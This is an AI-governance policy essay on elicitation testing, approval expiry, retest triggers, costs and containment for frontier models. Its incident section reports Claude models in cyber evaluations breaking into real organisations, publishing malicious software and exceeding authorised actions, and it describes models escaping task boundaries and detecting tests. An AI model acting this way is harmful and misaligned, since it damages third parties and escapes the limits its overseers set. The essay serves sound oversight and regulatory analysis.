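Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set its safety margin in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for more efficient training methods. The company wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed that year improved performance on some benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single good method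 could have used up most of Anthropic's margin.

### How long does an approval last?

If methods improve at a steady rate, the regulator can estimate when a model that passed will reach the threshold:

approval life in months = (threshold − score − unmeasured gap) / monthly gain.

The unmeasured gap is the elicitation gap on the day of the test, and the monthly gain is how many points new methods add to the same model each month.

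The hypothetical cyber model scored 50, and the regulator had excused its developer from fine-tuning that would probably have added another 8 points. If the threshold is 70 and new methods add 2 points a month, the approval lasts (70 − 50 − 8) / 2, or six months. The table shows what happens if one of these assumptions is wrong.

| What changes | Calculation | Approval life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (70 − 50 − 8) / 2 | 6 months |
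| New methods add 4 points a month | (70 − 50 − 8) / 4 | 3 months |
| Fine-tuning would have added only 2 points | (70 − 50 − 2) / 2 | 9 months |
| Fine-tuning would have added 25 points | (70 − 50 − 25) / 2 | None, because the model was over the threshold from the start |
| A new method suddenly adds 15 points | 70 − 50 − 8 − 15 = −3 | None, because the approval ends at once |

The last row assumes that the gains from the new method and the fine-tuning add up, taking the model to 73. If the new method only repeated the improvement from fine-tuning, the model would reach 65 and the approval would remain valid. A regulator would have to test the two together to find out which is the case.

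The regulator can also choose the interval between tests first, then calculate the highest score it should accept. With a gap of 8 points and a gain of 2 points a month, a six-month approval requires a score of 50 or less, so the invented model only just qualifies. A twelve-month approval would require 38 or less. The retest has to begin well before the approval runs out. If the test takes 20 business days and officials need another month to review it, the developer should start by the end of the fourth month.

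Passing a retest does not automatically extend the model's approval by another six months. If methods improve as fast as the regulator expected, the model reaches the threshold on schedule and the approval should end. The regulator can extend it only if progress was slower. Suppose methods added only 1 point a month, and after six months the model scored 64 with fine-tuning included. At the originally forecast rate of 2 points a month, the model would reach the threshold in three more months, so the regulator could extend the approval by that long.

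### Why steady growth is a doubtful assumption

Elicitation has often improved in jumps, as with Project Naptime and OpenAI's two settings for ARC-AGI-3. A forecast based on the average monthly gain before either discovery would have been far too low for the month of that discovery.

Past average gains also differ widely. METR's 8-point gain came from successive scaffolds that roughly represented a year of its own progress, which works out at about 0.7 points a month. At that rate, the invented model's approval would last 18 months. But a gain as large as the 26 points METR attributed to OpenAI's own training of GPT-4 would end it immediately. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* set out an approach to this kind of forecast in 2024, but warned that it contained a lot of guesswork, some of it not well justified.

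The gain may slow down for a particular model as it gets older. Researchers tend to move on to newer models, and extra tokens do little for an old one that soon gets stuck. A percentage score also has to rise more slowly as it approaches 100. But computing power gets cheaper, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money can afford longer runs each year even if nobody invents a new method.

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody finds a method powerful enough to end an approval. The chance that this happens during a six-month approval is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Shortening the approval to three months reduces the chance to about 14% but doubles the number of retests. It is better to combine an expiry date, which deals with gradual progress, with a rule that requires an early retest when something important changes.

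### Expiry dates and retest triggers

Measure 7.6 of the Code contains both kinds of rule, although they apply to a company's report to the AI Office and not to an official approval. A company must send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless one of three exceptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources such as tools have not changed since the last report.
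- The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer than a reference model for every risk that the company has identified.

A company might use the exception for unchanged models to argue that a model's capabilities are the same because its weights have not changed, even though others have learned to get much more out of it. An approval law should say that a better elicitation method counts as a change.

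The Code partly covers this case with a separate duty. A company must update its report, whatever the date, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. Examples from Samwald and colleagues include developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods", further training, new tools, more inference compute and serious incidents. The company must then repeat its full risk assessment, except for any parts that are still appropriate, using elicitation that is state of the art at that time.

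The Code is much stricter about a company's own changes to a model than about outsiders' discoveries. If the company improves the model, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the improvement. If an outsider finds a better way to use the existing model, the company only has to finish the assessment within "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the problem, and the model may stay on sale in the meantime. A regulator could set a deadline, such as 30 days, and require temporary limits on access until the new assessment is finished.

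Developers' early policies set shorter intervals. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that companies typically plan to test models during training and before and after deployment. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, required tests after a twofold increase in effective compute or a major algorithmic breakthrough, but set no interval in months.

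These intervals later became longer or disappeared. In October 2024, Anthropic moved to six months because it had found that, when testing every three months, its teams prioritized frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. It used calendar time because it had no good way to measure improvement in the methods. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version set no fixed interval. All three companies have since signed the Code, so its six-month rule and exceptions now apply to their most capable models.

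Anthropic's reason is fair, since a regulator would learn almost nothing from a rushed retest with the old scaffold. But six months is a long time if methods are adding 4 points a month. Triggers based on computing power do not solve this problem. They are useful mainly while a company is still training a model, because the computing power used to train a finished model stays the same when somebody invents a better scaffold for it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, adds more practical triggers, suggesting quick tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of later training, and before the company gives the model new tools or lets more teams use it.

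A regulator could base its own trigger for retests on how many points each approved model has left below the limit. Three months after approval, the invented model has 70 − 50 − 8 − 6, or 6 points left. When a new method appears, the government institute would try it on a few approved models. If the method typically added 7 points, the invented model would need an immediate retest, but a model with 30 points left could wait for its normal date. Because elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models, the institute should order a retest somewhat before its estimate reaches the limit.

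The approval could also state what would end it. The Code already requires a company to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for a model's safety would no longer hold. An approval might, for example, end if anyone inside or outside the company gets a score above 65 from the model. Outside researchers would then know what result to report, and the developer could not argue afterwards about whether an improvement was material.

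If a hosted model fails its retest, the developer still controls access and can withdraw the model, limit it to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, or add safeguards. If the higher score came from very long runs, the developer can cap the tokens each customer may use, although an attacker might get round the cap by opening several accounts. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a company must act once it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. The developer of the invented model should therefore not wait until the end of the sixth month.

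A failed retest can also affect newer models that got a lighter assessment because the company used the failed model as their reference model. Under the Code, if a reference model loses that status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped. That may be reasonable when the problem is missing paperwork, but it is far too long when a new method has just shown the reference model to be dangerous.

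### Published weights

Retesting works only while the developer can take a model back. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using them, remove the safeguards and try every method that appears later. If a retest then showed that the model had crossed the threshold, the regulator could not recall those copies. The Code's options of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would do little beyond stopping official downloads.

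An approval to publish therefore cannot really expire, so the first test has to leave enough margin for hidden capability and any gains made while the model remains useful to an attacker. Suppose it remains useful for three years. With a threshold of 70, a gap of 8 and a gain of 2 points a month, the regulator would have to allow for 80 points, so even a model that scored zero would fail. At METR's slower rate of 8 points a year, a model could pass with a score of up to 38, so the decision depends almost entirely on a growth rate that nobody knows.

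The formula is probably too harsh over such a long period, because growth is likely to slow as a model ages. The danger may also shrink, since three years later defenders may have fixed the security flaws that the model could exploit, and attackers may have better models to use. But none of this is certain, and a regulator that turns out to be wrong cannot reverse the decision.

A regulator can reduce the risk by requiring much stronger elicitation, such as the fine-tuning OpenAI did on gpt-oss-120b, before a model's weights are published than it would for a hosted model. It could also require a period of hosted access first, which the Code lists as a possible safeguard. Outside researchers would then have, say, six months to look for better methods while the developer could still withdraw the model.

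A developer may argue that publishing a model's weights adds little danger if equally capable weights are already public. The Code accepts a version of this argument for security, exempting a model from its rules on protecting weights if a more capable model's weights are already public. The argument is sound when the two models are equally capable under strong elicitation. But if the earlier model was approved after a weak test, developers could use each release to justify the next.

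Theft can create the same problem for a model that its developer meant to keep private. METR gives stolen weights as one reason for a safety margin, because malicious users could then improve the model themselves. An approval that expires after six months therefore also depends on the developer's security. If somebody steals the weights in the second month, cancelling the approval in the sixth won't stop the thief from using the model.

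## What would the testing cost, and what harm could it do?

Fine-tuning, second teams and six-monthly retests cost money, and some of them produce things that would be dangerous outside the laboratory. A regulator would have to weigh the expense and the danger against the harm from approving a badly tested model, and ask whether cheaper or safer methods would work as well.

### The price of one approval

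Running a model on ordinary benchmarks is cheap. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one AI agent on eight benchmarks at roughly $800 in model fees. Prices vary widely between models. In April 2025, running Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would have cost about $197 with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $1.57 with DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025).

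Strong elicitation costs more because it involves long runs on hard tasks, and many of those runs fail. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, 3,069 runs with nine models cost $125,606. Failed runs cost about $57 on average, and successful ones about $28. A model has to fail dangerous tasks to be approved, so its developer would often pay the higher rate.

Published budgets also omit some costs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tested security agents, counted model fees and paid look-up services but not servers, storage or the time analysts spent reviewing results.

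The computing bill for testing is likely to grow. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tracked prices for three benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming from April 2024 to November 2025. The cost of running the best-performing model rose by a factor of between 3 and 18 a year, while the price of reaching any fixed score fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. The bill for the best models can rise even as computation gets cheaper because they use far more of it.

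The range is too wide for long-term planning. A test that costs $100,000 today would cost $2.7 million in three years at the lower rate and $583 million at the higher rate. None of the three benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and the programming data are especially sparse. Even so, a legislature that fixed a testing fee in dollars would probably have to revise it soon.

The table gives a rough budget for one leading model.

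| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests with long runs | 200 tasks, ten runs each, at the $10 average AISI reported | $20,000 |
| Extra attempts at very hard tasks | Epoch AI's spending on 68 mathematical conjectures | $220,000 |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | The invented figure from the earlier worked example | $400,000 |
| Outside audit | Lower end of a published estimate for a thorough audit | $1,000,000 |
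| Total | | $1,640,000 |

This leaves out the developer's own staff, most of the biology testing and all later retests, so the true cost could easily be several times higher.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides outside audits into four levels. It estimates, with very high uncertainty, that the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes a few weeks to a few months. The second costs $1 million or more and takes several months, while the third and fourth could cost several million dollars a year. These audits cover a company's security and management as well as its tests, so an audit of elicitation alone should cost less.

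Brundage and colleagues say the cheapest level of audit cannot detect capabilities that only sophisticated elicitation brings out, so it would not be enough. They also describe that level as the peak of current practice. A best-available-elicitation standard would therefore need auditors to work at a level the industry has barely reached. If ten developers each released three major models a year, they would need 30 audits lasting several months each. Money alone would not quickly produce enough auditors who could do them well.

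### How much delay?

Auditors can reduce the delay that testing adds to a model's release by preparing their tasks and software while the developer is still training the model, and by running many tests at once. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) built software that spreads tests across hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. Reading transcripts, repairing scaffolds and fine-tuning are harder to speed up. The EU Code's 20 business days is a reasonable minimum for the work that requires a nearly finished model.

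Withdrawing a model after release disrupts customers more than delaying its release, because they have already built things with it. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after a White House directive banned foreign nationals from using them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration among cybersecurity and technology customers. A failed retest could cause the same disruption, so an approval law should give customers some notice unless the danger is immediate.

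### Who pays?

A $1.6 million test is about 0.16% of the budget for a developer that spends $1 billion a year on research, and 16% for one that spends $10 million. If every developer had to meet the same standard, the largest companies would hardly notice the cost, but some smaller competitors might give up.

One solution is to apply the standard only to large companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research, though they offer the figure only as an illustration. Anthropic's policy framework, which its draft bill follows, uses a similar test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research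 spending exceeded $1 billion.

A threshold based on the model itself, such as the computing power used to train it, tends to catch more small companies over time. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that today's frontier model soon becomes ordinary, so a fixed threshold eventually covers companies that may be unable to comply. But an exemption for small companies could miss a dangerous model that one of them built cheaply by fine-tuning published weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread well beyond the largest developers, and say they have no very good answer to this.

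Exempting plainly weaker models would reduce the burden further. The EU Code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models could define this exemption, provided that the reference model had passed tests with strong elicitation. The falling prices that Gundlach and colleagues report would also help, since a model that only matches last year's best should cost much less to run. The exemption should not cover a model with extra training in a dangerous field, because it could be weak in general but unusually good at, say, designing toxins.

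Shared test facilities would also help, because each developer would otherwise have to build its own secure environments, simulated networks and monitoring software. These cost about the same whether the developer tests one model or ten. Once Kapoor and colleagues built their shared software, they completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. The tasks in those runs were far easier than a long cyberattack, but developers could share the cost of a realistic test environment in the same way. A public facility could charge large developers the full cost and small ones only for the computing they used. It would need very strong security, because it might have access to several companies' unreleased models at once.

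### Dangerous by-products

Fine-tuning a model for a cyber test leaves the developer with a more dangerous set of weights to protect. Deleting those weights after the test reduces the risk, but an auditor may need them, or at least the data used to make them, to check the score.

The training examples can be dangerous too, and a transcript of a successful run may serve as instructions. Attackers could also learn what works from a public register of elicitation methods. The register should therefore make general methods public, such as preserving a model's reasoning between steps, and restrict access to anything specific to weapons. Some small developers would then find it harder to know what the law required.

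Every outside team with access to the weights also adds a risk of theft. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could already steal the leading developers' weights. Auditors can fine-tune a model through the developer's servers without holding a copy, as METR did with GPT-4. For auditors who need to examine the model's internal activity, Brundage and colleagues suggest working at the company's offices or on monitored devices, with different people seeing different parts of the secret material. Anthropic and AISI have helped test a system that lets auditors and developers protect their data from each other, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

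### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, cyber tests caused harm outside the laboratory. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations.

The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular. In four runs, a model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database of several hundred rows. In a fifth, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, an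 experimental model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The models had reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities, although they were not helpful-only versions. The first incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in July, and the first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Six runs in 141,006 is a low rate, but a standard requiring more attempts and longer runs would create more opportunities for such accidents.

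In a separate incident, AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took actions that the testers had not authorised. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones, but outside partners' evaluations of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed by 31 August. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had also paused some training.

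If an accident halted testing like this for several weeks, the review deadline in Gottheimer and Lawler's bill might pass, and the developer could then release a barely tested model. An approval law should pause the review period during a safety halt and require a court or senior official to review any halt that exceeds a set length.

### What containment would the law have to require?

A law could start from the rules that Anthropic now asks outside organisations to follow when they test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out five main ones:

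- Testers run the model in a sealed environment, normally with no internet access, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- They first have the model look for ways out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment.
- They confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that cannot solve a task often looks for a way round it outside the exercise.
- They tell the model which targets and actions are allowed. They phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.
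- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and stop the run if it goes beyond the limits.

Anthropic can enforce these rules only by refusing access to its models. A law should also bind government testers and require them to report breaches promptly to the regulator and to any organisation affected. It should specify who pays for the damage, since a small testing company may not be able to.

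Containment can weaken elicitation. A real attacker has internet access, and a model tested without it may perform worse. Strict limits may also make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic allows internet access in some cases, after checking with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. Where they can't, testers could build a simulated internet, or the regulator could require a larger safety margin to account for the missing tools.

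### Too much caution and too little

A developer's staff can use unpublished software, a version of the model that never refuses and a very large computing budget, so they may reach a score that no criminal group could match. If a regulator refused approval because of that score, the public would lose a useful model and gain little safety. It could also lose safety benefits, since companies use advanced models to find and fix flaws in their own software.

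States have more resources than criminals, but they may not need an AI model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a sophisticated attacker might find it easier to attack directly than to spend heavily on bringing out a model's abilities. They think this changes once a model exceeds human ability or makes attacks much cheaper at scale. Testing with a laboratory's full resources is therefore most useful for models that would save even strong attackers a lot of work.

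The costs of too much and too little testing can go into one rough calculation. Let *p* be the chance that real attackers could do serious harm with the model, and *r* the amount by which stronger elicitation raises the chance of discovering this. Let *H* be the average harm from approving such a model. On the other side, let *T* be the cost of the extra testing and *D* the cost of the delay. Let *f* be the added chance of refusing a model that is safe in practice, and *L* the loss from refusing it. The stronger testing is worthwhile if

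*p* × *r* × *H* > *T* + *D* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

The figures in this example are invented. A model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and better elicitation raises the chance of detecting the danger from 50% to 90%. The testing costs $2 million and the delay costs $50 million. If the model is safe, the testing also adds a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, which would lose society $1 billion. The total expected cost is $92 million, so the testing is worthwhile if the average harm from approving a dangerous model would be more than about $1.15 billion. If the model has only a 1% chance of being dangerous, that harm would have to exceed about $25 billion.

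On these figures, nearly all the cost comes from delay and mistaken refusals rather than the testing fee, so a regulator would gain more by starting tests early and choosing its threshold carefully than by saving on computing. The calculation also supports a lighter test for clearly weaker models, since they have a lower *p*.

Making it harder to refuse approval could reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic's draft bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping control. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed so far had caused deaths or damage on the scale the bill requires. But a regulator that has to prove a near-term danger of that size may let through a model that is quite likely to be dangerous.

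The regulator would do better to vary the consequences according to what testers needed to make the model cross the threshold. If it took a laboratory's full resources, the regulator could approve the model for use on the developer's servers but require stronger protection for its weights. If methods that criminals could use were enough, the developer would need strong safeguards before any release.

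Under-testing has already caught Anthropic by surprise. After the summer's incidents, the company acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not warned it of such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developer intended. The checks failed to predict what models would do, not what they could do, so stronger elicitation of cyber skills might not have prevented this failure. Anthropic has since added a test that gives the model a hacking exercise with no permitted solution.

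### Would another approach do the job for less?

A regulator could assume that a model has the dangerous capability and test only the safeguards. Nobody would then need to create a more dangerous version of the model or argue over whether the testers had tried hard enough to raise its score. Anthropic says the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked what its models did in the July incidents. The American and British government institutes already test Anthropic's safeguards, and the company considers such independent checks increasingly important.

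Testers must still find the best ways of getting round the safeguards, so weak testing remains a problem. A developer with a harmless model would also have to pay for protection it did not need. And safeguards on a company's servers do nothing once somebody has stolen or published the weights.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate companies instead of individual models. Their rules could cover how a developer protects its secrets, screens its staff and uses models internally, which capability tests don't examine. They also warn that if the law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. An approval threshold gives developers the same reason, even if the law first selects developers by their spending. Regulating companies therefore doesn't fix weak elicitation by itself, although company rules could include a duty to test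 well.

Two American measures take a similar approach. A draft Senate bill would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

Monitoring after release shows what real users do, adds little delay, and can reveal misuse that no tester imagined. But it can detect problems too late, as Anthropic's own evaluations showed. The company generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and it missed the first break-in for about three months, much longer than a determined attacker needs. Ball notes that developers who publish their models' weights often cannot monitor use at all.

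| Approach | Cost and delay | Danger created by testing | Risk of over-caution | If someone steals or publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best available elicitation | High, mostly before release | High for cyber and biology | High if testers far outdo attackers | The result is still useful |
| Assume the capability, test safeguards | Moderate, before release | Low to moderate | High for weaker models | Offers almost no protection |
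| Regulate the company | Continuing, with little delay per model | Low | Depends on the rules | Security rules make theft less likely |
| Monitor after release | Continuing, with little delay | Low | Low | Stops working |

All three can be combined with the standard. A company's size could determine who has to comply, with a separate rule for small developers whose models show signs of danger. Cheap tests could then identify the models that need strong elicitation. Monitoring after release could reveal methods that testers had missed and prompt an early retest.

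The law could also let a developer skip the most hazardous elicitation if it accepts that its model has the capability and protects the model as if it had crossed the threshold. This would be especially useful in biology, where both the retrained model and the training examples may be dangerous. The option should not be available to a developer who wants to publish the model's weights, because users could remove the safeguards. It would also be a poor substitute for testing where the danger is loss of control, since safeguards against human misuse may not stop a model that acts on its own.
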